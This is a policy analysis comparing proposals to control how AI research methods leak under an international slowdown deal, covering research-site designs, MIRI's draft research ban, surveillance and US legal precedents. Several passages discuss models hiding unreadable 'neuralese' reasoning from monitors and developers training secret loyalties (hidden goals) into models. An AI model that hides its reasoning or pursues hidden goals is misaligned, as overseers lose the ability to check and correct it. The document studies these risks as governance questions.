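Under filtered transparency, researchers and their chips are inside a physical security boundary with American and Chinese auditors. Information can come in freely, but only three things may leave: weights going to inference data centres, reports that both governments have redacted and approved, and people. Depending on how much the governments redact, the public could learn nearly as much as from an open site, or little.

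The group expects most leaks to come from people, because researchers go home and remember what they have read. The third design, algorithmic security, therefore keeps researchers and auditors on site and forbids them to communicate with anyone outside. Even a redacted report is too risky, since someone could hide weights in its wording. Weights still go to the inference data centres, but one of the scenario's authors imagines outsiders learning only an occasional yes or no. Governments would have to trust the auditors inside, because they could no longer supervise them.

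| | Open | Filtered | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read new methods | Everyone | Researchers and auditors on site | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave |
| What outsiders learn | Almost all code and results | Redacted reports | Almost nothing |
| Algorithmic progress that leaks | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world | 90% | 40% | 0% |

The percentages are guesses by members of the group. To estimate the leaks, they considered how much future progress would come from ideas that an open site would reveal, such as new architectures, and how much would come from large datasets that would mostly stay in the opaque database. They call the results very rough, say they are not security experts, and invite security experts to produce better estimates, especially of how soon methods would leak.

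The filtered site leaks 70 per cent as much as the open one, so an elaborate security boundary may provide less secrecy than it seems to. Even the sealed site leaks something, which is consistent with RAND's caution about its own strictest level of protection.

### What the leaks would be worth

A leak of 67 per cent could mean several things. In this example, it means the share of progress that leaks, measured on a logarithmic scale because efficiency gains multiply. If declared laboratories make their methods *G* times as efficient and a share *s* of that progress leaks, a covert programme's methods become *G*^*s* times as efficient.

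| Gain at declared sites | Covert programme's gain, open | Filtered | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 102 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 59,000-fold | 1,570 | 175 | 4.7 |

The last row assumes that efficiency triples every year for ten years. A 1,000-fold gain over the same period means that efficiency doubles every year, and a 10-fold gain means that it rises by 26 per cent a year.

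Open sites help a covert programme far less when methods improve slowly. After a 1,000-fold gain from better methods, the programme has 39 times as much effective compute with open sites as with sealed ones. After a 10-fold gain, it has only 3.4 times as much. An open site with a 10-fold gain helps the programme about as much as a sealed site with a 59,000-fold gain, so a government that can hold algorithmic progress to 10-fold has little need to hide the results.

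But it would have to slow progress drastically. If regulators only doubled the time each improvement took, progress that would otherwise be threefold a year would still produce a 243-fold gain in ten years, and the open design would pass on a 40-fold gain.

The assumption about logarithms could be wrong in either direction. The Transformer alone accounted for most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, so the real outcome might depend on whether one or two ideas leaked. A covert programme would also gain less from methods that work best in very large runs.

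One author guesses that an open site would protect 90 per cent of model weights, a filtered site 99 per cent and a sealed site 99.9 per cent. If so, moving from a filtered to an open site would increase leaks of weights tenfold, while leaks of methods would rise by less than half. A programme with stolen weights also avoids the training run, so weight leaks could be the more serious drawback of openness.

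### Why the plan relies on chips for progress

The group would let AI keep improving during the deal, because it expects AI systems to do much of the safety research and weak systems would help less. It also doubts that the deal would last indefinitely. It therefore wants most of the improvement to come from building more chips, and regulators to hold algorithms back.

Declared laboratories could raise their effective compute 1,000-fold by using methods that are 1,000 times as efficient, or by using methods that are 10 times as efficient on 100 times as many chips. With open sites, a covert programme would gain 102-fold in the first case and 4.7-fold in the second. Inspectors can count and guard the extra chips, but nobody can take back a method, as *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* points out. The response proposes steering companies towards algorithmic advances that are hard to pass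 on, such as large collections of training environments and software designed for particular chips.

More chips would also let companies use safer methods that need more compute. Today's leading models reason in words before they answer, and people can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in streams of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", might be more efficient but would be much harder to monitor. Governments could ban neuralese, and companies could use the extra chips to make up for the lost efficiency.

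The drawback is that the chips remain if the deal fails. One author compares them to dry tinder, because companies that resumed racing would have far more compute than when they stopped.

"Plan A*", a rival proposal discussed in the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, reverses the priorities by having governments restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance as fast as the shortage allows. The commenter who favours it thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. There would be fewer chips on which to run leaked algorithms, but nearly all progress would be algorithmic and therefore prone to leaking, so open publication would be harder to justify.

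### Would regulators make better decisions?

The group prefers open sites mainly because it fears poor regulation more than covert programmes. Governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban, and which kinds of safety research are worth doing even though they also advance capabilities. If methods are secret, the best-informed people governments can ask are employees of the companies they regulate. Consulting rival companies helps, because each will readily report a competitor's recklessness, but every company has reasons to oppose rules that bind the whole industry. If methods were published, governments could also consult informed people without that conflict of interest.

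Some evidence from practice suggests that restricted access makes auditing worse. It comes from a post in Planned Obsolescence, which The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) describes as Ajeya Cotra's newsletter. The post is by a METR staff member who had led work on the organisation's Frontier Risk Report, which examines the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to decide in advance what it wanted to argue and show that each question was clearly connected to that argument. Staff could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said theirs did not. They could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

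Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers to the questionnaire, and the companies could redact anything they wanted. A friend of the post's author compared the questionnaire to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had received. When colleagues outside the group saw the material, they raised many new considerations. In another exercise, one employee tested a company's safeguards for three weeks and had to keep his progress from his manager.

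This is good evidence that outside auditors need more freedom, but weaker evidence that everyone needs to see everything. An auditor at a filtered site could have the blueprints and ask open-ended questions, but could not discuss the answers with the wider field, where METR found the new considerations. The post's author expects that society will mostly get some form of third-party auditing, which is METR's own business, and says that anything short of full openness would make AI systems harder to trust.

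According to the supplement, public logs would also help with enforcement. A company planning a forbidden training run can study a small team of overworked auditors and guess what they will check, but it can't easily predict what thousands of strangers will look for in the logs. This argument is persuasive for cheating at a declared site, but it doesn't apply to chips that inspectors don't know about.

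The group also worries that openness could lead to "safety theatre", in which a company avoids research that might embarrass it, such as tests of how its models misbehave, because it could not hide the results. At a filtered site, only auditors and other companies would see the results. The right to buy compute at an open site partly addresses the problem, because outsiders could run the tests themselves, but someone would have to pay for them.

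The claim about regulation seems sound where it concerns knowledge, because more people would find more mistakes. But a government under pressure from a large industry may still ignore a well-documented danger.

### Would companies stop racing for better methods?

AI companies now compete largely by finding methods that their rivals don't have. The group argues that companies would have much less reason to look for new methods if every discovery became public at once. The supplement gives the example of neuralese, meaning model reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company fears that another will give it up first. With open sites, a company could see that no rival was seriously pursuing neuralese, and would gain little from pursuing it itself. Séb Krier, a critic who once worked for the British government, objected that the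 plan would destroy the commercial incentive to develop algorithms, and the group replied that this was the intention.

The incentive falls further when more companies share the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method costs $2 billion to develop and adds $10 billion to the whole industry's profits. If ten companies share the benefit equally, the discoverer gets $1 billion and loses money. If only three do, it gets $3.3 billion and still makes a profit. Only a handful of companies now train the leading models, so they might keep looking for improvements that enlarge the market for all of them. The group accepts that some of this incentive would survive, and that many researchers enjoy the work whatever it pays.

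A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's Alignment Forum post about the scenario, makes the related objection that the discoverer still gets to use the method first. Rivals could read about it the same day but might need months to train a new model with it. That short lead could be worth a lot in a fast-growing market.

Openness can also speed up research. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion argues that most technological progress over the past two centuries came from people giving their ideas away, and that stopping this would slow AI more than removing the profit from secrecy would. Bostrom warned that openness may also leave companies less time for safety work. The group relies on regulators to deal with both problems by limiting algorithmic progress directly, and describes the weaker commercial incentive as a second layer of defence. Without the regulators' limits,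 openness could easily make the race faster.

Companies would also lose the incentive to fund safety research, because they would have to share any better technique with competitors who paid nothing. One author suggests large public subsidies, or a temporary patent that lets the inventor of a safety technique release a more capable model than its rivals are allowed to. Subsidies look simpler. The patent would reward safety work with permission to take more risk, so regulators would need to be confident that the technique worked.

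### Would power be less concentrated?

If everyone knew the best methods, new companies could enter the market and companies in more countries could catch up. The group hopes the AI industry would then resemble the car industry, with many suppliers under many governments. Customers could switch suppliers if their current one's models served its owner or government instead of its customers.

Newcomers would still need chips, which under this plan would be in buildings that governments inspect. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. Companies with good secrets would lose power, but some of it would go to the companies that could raise the most money and to the two governments.

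The supplement also claims that open sites would almost eliminate secret loyalties, meaning hidden goals that a developer trains into a model, because anyone could follow the record of how the company had trained it. But in the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one of the group acknowledges that most of the training data would stay in the opaque database, where only AI systems could inspect it. A developer could put a hidden goal in that data, so much would depend on whether people could trust the AI systems inspecting it.

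Another commenter there would rather have the weights than the code and data, because researchers have more techniques for examining a finished model. The group will not release weights, since removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training one from published code. Letting outsiders run experiments on the weights inside the research centre is a reasonable compromise. This would be less convenient for them than having a copy, but it would not give a covert programme a model.

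Openness about research would come with close monitoring of everyone else. A critic of *AI 2040* points out that governments would have physical access to the data centres that would handle most of the economy's AI use. The plan would let some customers use AI without anyone keeping a record, but the critic says this guarantee would cover 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with a limit of 100 billion for recorded use. The privacy rules would also be easy to drop, because nothing else in the deal depends on them. Kokotajlo's group replies that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that governments could spy on AI users under the alternatives too.

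One participant in that discussion objects more generally that any plan to spread power has a similar version that leaves the power with whoever carries it out. For example, the two governments could keep the logs to themselves. The group concedes that the protection fails if Washington and Beijing collude, but considers an arrangement among several governments much less dangerous than control by one. That seems right, but the claim about power then depends on the two governments publishing information that might embarrass them.

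### What the United States would give up

American companies lead in AI partly because of their methods, and an open site would reveal those methods to China. Planned Obsolescence says this would give up "a huge chunk" of the country's lead, and that the deal's limits on compute would probably shrink the rest. Unpublished methods may reach a capable country within a year anyway. In that case the United States would be giving up months of advantage in exchange for inspection rights, though a president would still find that hard to defend.

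China might not want the deal either. Kokotajlo's group expects Beijing to sign because China is behind and stands to lose a race. The critic of *AI 2040* puts the American lead at about eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Chinese leaders might therefore expect to catch up without letting American inspectors into their data centres. The group accepts that such an expectation would weaken China's reasons for signing, but says it would strengthen America's.

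A filtered site would hide research methods from the rest of the world but not from the American and Chinese governments, whose auditors would work inside it. One commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion points out that these are the states best able to run large covert programmes. If both learned of a method that could produce superintelligence on few chips, each could use it in secret. Filtering would still help keep the method from terrorists and smaller states, which may be reason enough to do it.

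The difference between the two designs is also fairly small if regulators hold algorithms back. After a 10-fold gain, a covert programme with access to open sites would have 1.6 times the effective compute it would get from filtered ones. After a 1,000-fold gain, it would have four times as much. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on how likely a covert programme is to succeed. One author puts the chance that such a programme overtakes the declared projects, or comes close enough to force them to speed up, at about 20 per cent, which is high enough to matter even to people who worry more about regulation.

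### If the deal collapsed

The same author cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown agreement has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is nearly 7 per cent a year. If that happened, every government and company would enter the new race knowing all the methods the open sites had revealed.

Under the plan, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could easily defend them. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its data centres before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller agreed stocks of chips. Governments could therefore reverse a 100-fold increase in chips, but not a 100-fold improvement in methods, which strengthens the case for relying on chips.

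Deterrence through threats to data centres may not work as planned. The critic of *AI 2040* contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect incoming missiles. No instrument gives as clear a warning of dangerous AI, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. One country might also threaten the other's data centres over an unrelated quarrel, or because its own economy depended less on such centres.

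Existing open-weight models are another problem that would remain after the deal ended. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that a newly published method might make an old model much more capable without a large training run. The plan's ban on releasing advanced weights wouldn't prevent this, because the old models' weights are already public. Another commenter thinks governments should prefer policies they can amend, and that full openness isn't one. Governments could later close an open site and keep its new discoveries secret, but they couldn't take back what it had already published.

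### Resistance and unsettled disputes

Companies would lose some of their most valuable property. The group agrees that open sites and the slowdown together would cut AI companies' profits sharply in the short run. It also expects opposition from parts of the American government and accepts that there may be a legal case for compensation. One author mentions a milder version in which companies publish their methods but hold enforceable patents on them for a time. Outsiders could still read and check the methods, but a covert programme could also read them and would ignore the patents.

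Another commenter on the reply to Krier expects companies to use their influence over governments to obstruct and evade the rules. One of the scenario's authors answers that total research transparency is "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan. Governments could instead adopt a filtered site, which would require companies to disclose less. That option makes the deal easier to negotiate, but several of the benefits claimed for it, including the weaker race and the protection against secret loyalties, come mostly from openness. The group would therefore have less reason for optimism about a deal with filtered sites.

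The plan also doesn't explain how governments would settle disagreements about what they find in the logs. In the scenario, the advance in continual learning comes from a Chinese company. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The critic of *AI 2040* argues that international agreements exist to avoid such confrontations, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as an example of a procedure meant to do this. Without such a procedure, countries would hesitate to put their data centres at a rival's mercy.

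The group replies that it debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that even unstructured bargaining with good information is better than the present situation. That is a fair defence of openness as a source of facts, but by the time the presidents agree on a ban, any covert programme already has the company's results. Keeping a new method inside the site while both governments examined it would give them a chance to ban it before a covert programme obtained it, though researchers who went home in the meantime could take the idea with them.

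## Banning some research and reviewing the rest before publication

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments ban much of the research that improves AI, so that there would be fewer new methods to publish, keep secret or steal. The authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which published the draft in November 2025. They fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction and want to postpone it until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think might take decades. Their plan is much stricter than the one in *AI 2040*, where research continues under monitoring.

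### The limits on training

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would apply these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data first, uses only approved methods, and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
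| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Illegal |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep it at a declared site |

Older models have a separate limit because many of them already have public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using those models, but think governments could stop anyone from making large changes to them.

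These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have outlawed it. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, assuming fast, low-precision arithmetic. At the slower speed in the earlier examples, 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years. An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the cap, but only slowly. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses that need further study.

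### Why the draft also limits research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they would do it because ordinary algorithmic progress would otherwise bring dangerous training below any fixed computing threshold. Governments might then eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

A single discovery could also weaken the cap suddenly. One estimate is that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump might come with little warning. An approach to AI unlike today's might need so few chips that a cap on compute would hardly restrain it.

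If methods kept improving threefold a year, a developer could legally match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 100 times the draft's cap, after 4.2 years. Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. The same gain would then take 42 to 420 years if progress slowed in proportion to effort, or 13 to 42 years if it fell only with the square root of effort.

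Even 13 years would be a large improvement on 4.2, but Scher calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. The estimate also depends on people's reluctance to break the law, which would matter less if AI systems did the research.

### Controlled and banned research

An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and one of its divisions would classify restricted research as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Banned research would be illegal, and countries could not fund it, teach it, publish it or provide chips for it. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

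A separate draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Under Article III, a new international agency would answer to a conference of all member states, whereas the November draft gives the final say to the United States and China. Article VIII also restricts more research than the November draft does.

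| Research | MIRI draft, November 2025 | Book-site treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to train general-purpose AI | Restricted if they significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed | Restricted if they improve capabilities or efficiency at all |
| Training spread over many sites | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored sites | Restricted |
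| Training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds | Restricted | Not listed separately |
| Training methods for consumer hardware | Not listed, though the notes suggest restricting research on consumer chips suited to training if it threatens verification | Restricted |
| Approaches other than machine learning | Restricted if they would materially advance towards superintelligence | Restricted |
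| Better manufacturing of AI chips and their components | Restricted | Restricted |
| Faster or more efficient AI chip designs | Restricted | Restricted |

The ban's success could depend on the word "dramatically" in the first row. Ten methods that each make training 26 per cent more efficient produce a tenfold gain together, though none looks dramatic alone. A ban on dramatic gains would therefore miss the ordinary progress that worries Scher and colleagues. They write in their notes that a ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is closer to the book's treaty. But the book's wording could also prohibit a new model design whose only benefit was that finished models cost less to run.

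### From research plan to publication

Suppose a university team wants to train a system to read medical scans from fewer examples than usual. The topic is legal, but the method might also help general-purpose AI learn from less data.

Scher suggests that researchers in high-risk fields register their plans before they start, which the draft agreement's articles on research do not require. Software could screen the plans to limit delays. Registration would mainly stop people from breaking the ban by accident, but anyone who avoided it also could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rules. Scher acknowledges, however, that it is hard to predict where research will lead. This team, for example, can't know beforehand whether its method will help general-purpose models.

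The reviewers classify the project as controlled research, and its government monitors the work. The team can do training runs below 10²² FLOP without separate approval. For a larger run, it must show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and they may not take any data away. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

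Larger runs may use only methods on an approved list, so a team could use a new method only in small runs until the technical body approved it. This would make it hard to find out whether new methods work at scale, but it would not stop anyone from discovering them. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which reporting begins.

Scher also proposes that the team send its finished paper to the authorities before publication, so they can check whether it contains banned research, perhaps with the help of automated classifiers. Scher's outline includes no deadline or right of appeal, and researchers whose careers depend on publishing would want both. This review could also come too late, because many computer scientists post their code publicly as they write it. Scher says this practice would have to change in high-risk fields.

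Suppose the team finds halfway through that its method cuts the compute needed to train any large model by a factor of ten. Under the draft, each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries and share the reports with the coalition's research division.

The division could not keep such a report to itself, because another article of the draft requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives that is relevant to compliance, without filtering it. An honest report could therefore reveal the method to a government with a covert programme. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting researchers report what a method achieves without explaining how it works, but inspectors would then not know what to look for in other people's code.

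Outside scientists would lose much of their ability to judge whether the cap was too loose or needlessly strict, because they could neither study banned methods nor read the technical body's full test results. The body could test new models and use the results to update the thresholds. According to MIRI, the body would keep the details secret unless its director thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

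### Checking researchers and organisations

Inspectors can't reliably find small experiments, so enforcement would depend heavily on watching people. Under the draft, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would also let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts.

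Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, based partly on lists of contributors to published models. They also cite David Luan, head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Governments could plausibly keep track of groups that small. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might have an important idea.

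Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their existing models but not develop better ones. To check that they comply, Scher considers secure offices where staff may not bring their own devices, and software that monitors their work devices. Inspectors could also monitor what people ask AI models to do, since a capable model might carry out banned research itself. The police could recruit for fake covert programmes to catch people willing to join a real one.

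Scher also suggests lie detectors as an extra check, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 researchers, 10 of whom are doing banned work. If the test catches 80 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the innocent, it will flag 8 guilty people and 999 innocent ones. Screening any large group has this problem when few members are guilty. A positive result could justify a closer look, which is how Scher would use it, but not punishment.

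The draft proposes combining penalties with help in finding other work. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar scheme might be cheap compared with the surveillance, at least for the few thousand people with the most relevant skills.

Scher remains unsure how easily governments could verify a ban. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem.

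### Who would draw the line

Neither draft says exactly which projects would be illegal. Scher leaves the question out of his 2026 paper, and as of early November 2026, MIRI's list of the team's publications included no later report on it.

Under the November draft, the technical body could change the definition of restricted research, but either the United States or China could veto the change. In an urgent case, the director could change the definition immediately, but the change would last only thirty days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

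The dispute in *AI 2040* over a Chinese company's advance in continual learning is a test of these rules. If the research division had already banned that kind of work, the company would have been breaking the law from the start. If it had not, the director could ban the work for thirty days, after which the Chinese government could let it resume. This process is more orderly than an argument between two presidents, but it would not settle a real disagreement. Each government would also have a reason to protect the methods its own companies were best at.

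### Safety research and honest discoveries

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop this method, which also helped turn language models into useful chatbots. If reviewers had banned it for increasing capabilities, developers would have lost one of their main ways of making models refuse harmful requests.

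Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions only after researchers had spent years solving problems in controlling AI, so if the ban slowed that work, it would have to last longer. Kokotajlo's group wants AI to keep improving during a deal partly because stronger systems could do more of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones might be too dangerous to rely on.

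The draft would let safety researchers keep studying models that predate the agreement and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could also allow larger runs for safety evaluations. But these exemptions apply to training runs, and the article on restricted research has no exemption for safety methods that also improve capabilities. Classifying such methods as controlled rather than banned would let the work continue, though reviewers might still stop researchers from publishing it.

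Honest scientists would sometimes rediscover a banned method. An inspector who found it in a company's code might not be able to tell whether the staff had stumbled on it, stolen it or done forbidden research. Prompt reporting would be good evidence of innocence, but people would report only if they felt safe. The article that creates the reporting system does not promise immunity to those who use it.

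Suppose 10,000 scientists work in neighbouring fields and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a forbidden discovery in a given year. They would make about ten such discoveries a year, and even if they reported nine out of ten, about one a year would go unreported. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that fear of punishment could seriously damage the ban by discouraging scientists from reporting.

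### Surveillance of legitimate science

Scher warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly. A government could accuse a critic of doing banned research and refuse to show the evidence because it might spread dangerous knowledge. A register of the best AI researchers and their employers would also help foreign intelligence services decide whom to recruit.

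The draft would allow a researcher's home government to oversee interviews. This would protect the researcher from foreign officials but not from that government. Scher and colleagues also suggest defining the powers narrowly, having several countries control them, and being open about their use.

They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. People who think it is far off would see the proposal as accepting immediate surveillance for protection that might not be needed for decades.

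### What American law allows

In the United States, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons or fissile material is secret from the start unless officials decide that publishing it would be harmless. This "born secret" rule can apply even to information produced by private citizens who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Act a reasonable model for classifying AI research.

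The courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked this out from unclassified sources and interviews. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper printed similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article, which the judge's order had held back for about six months.

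The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors to keep a patent application secret if it affects national security. They can't get the patent, and the order may forbid them to publish or use the invention. Scher and colleagues cite this as another precedent, but the law covers only inventions in patent applications, so it would not apply to an AI researcher who published a paper without seeking a patent.

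Export controls have a similar gap. American companies need a licence to share some technologies with foreigners, even those working in the United States, because the law treats sharing as an export. But the main export regulations generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. A company might therefore need a licence to explain a method privately to a foreign engineer, but not to publish it. Export law can help protect a company's secrets, but under this exemption it would do little to stop published methods from reaching a covert programme.

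A new law would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A rule that stops people from publishing is a prior restraint, and Mark and Scher explain that American courts presume such rules unconstitutional. The government would have to show that a publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It could rarely show this for a paper on efficient training. The harm might be irreparable, but it would not be immediate, because someone would first have to train a dangerous model.

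Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which people write and discuss with each other, but not model weights, which only give instructions to a machine. Academic research would probably have stronger protection than corporate research. The government would therefore find it easier to restrict the release of weights than to restrict the university papers that gradually weaken a compute threshold. A licensing system in which companies need approval before they train or release a model would also be easier to defend.

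Congress would have to pass a law before an agency could ban research or review it before publication, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. The MIRI draft would let an international official redefine restricted research immediately. A treaty would not solve the constitutional problem, because it can't override the First Amendment. The United States might promise to ban research and then find that its courts would not allow the ban, and China could treat that as a breach.

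Prosecutions would be difficult too, because proving in court that someone leaked a secret may mean revealing more of it. Lawyers may disagree with parts of this analysis, which comes from *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). On its page for the paper, MIRI describes it as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

Milder measures would face fewer legal obstacles. The government could stop funding some kinds of research, and Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic efforts could begin with funding and publication. They expect this to have some effect because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scientists might also set their own limits, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led to voluntary guidelines against some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But voluntary limits would do little to restrain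 a state's covert programme.

### How control of cryptography failed

Scher and colleagues list the American government's past attempts to control cryptography research as one of their precedents. This history shows that a government can impose such controls, but it is poor evidence that they work.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The following year an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned a professional society for engineers in a letter that publishing such work might break arms export rules, which treated cryptography as a weapon. Researchers presented their papers anyway. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but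 withdrew it after protests.

In the early 1980s, the NSA and some academics tried a compromise in which authors could send the agency their papers for review before publication. This resembled the review Scher proposes for AI, except that authors did not have to take part or follow the agency's advice.

Even good secrecy could not stop other people from having the same idea. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, but this kept the method from the public for only about four years.

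The courts weakened the controls further in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the export rules required a licence. According to Mark and Scher, a district court agreed with him in 1996 that software could be speech. An appeal court later distinguished code that people read from code that only machines use. Its decision is not binding, so the law on software as speech remains unsettled. The government took most commercial cryptography off its list of weapons in 1996 and relaxed the remaining export rules in 2000.

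American export controls on encryption affected products more than ideas. For much of the 1990s, companies sold weaker encryption abroad because they could not get licences to export stronger versions. A government that regulates AI would probably also find chips easier to control than training methods, because companies have to make and sell chips, while anyone can copy a method.

A ban on AI research would be easier to enforce, in one respect, than the NSA's efforts to restrict encryption research. Anyone with an ordinary computer could test and use a new encryption method, whereas many AI methods are of little use without a large cluster, which inspectors might find. This helps least with methods that greatly reduce the number of chips needed, which are also the ones that most weaken a compute threshold.
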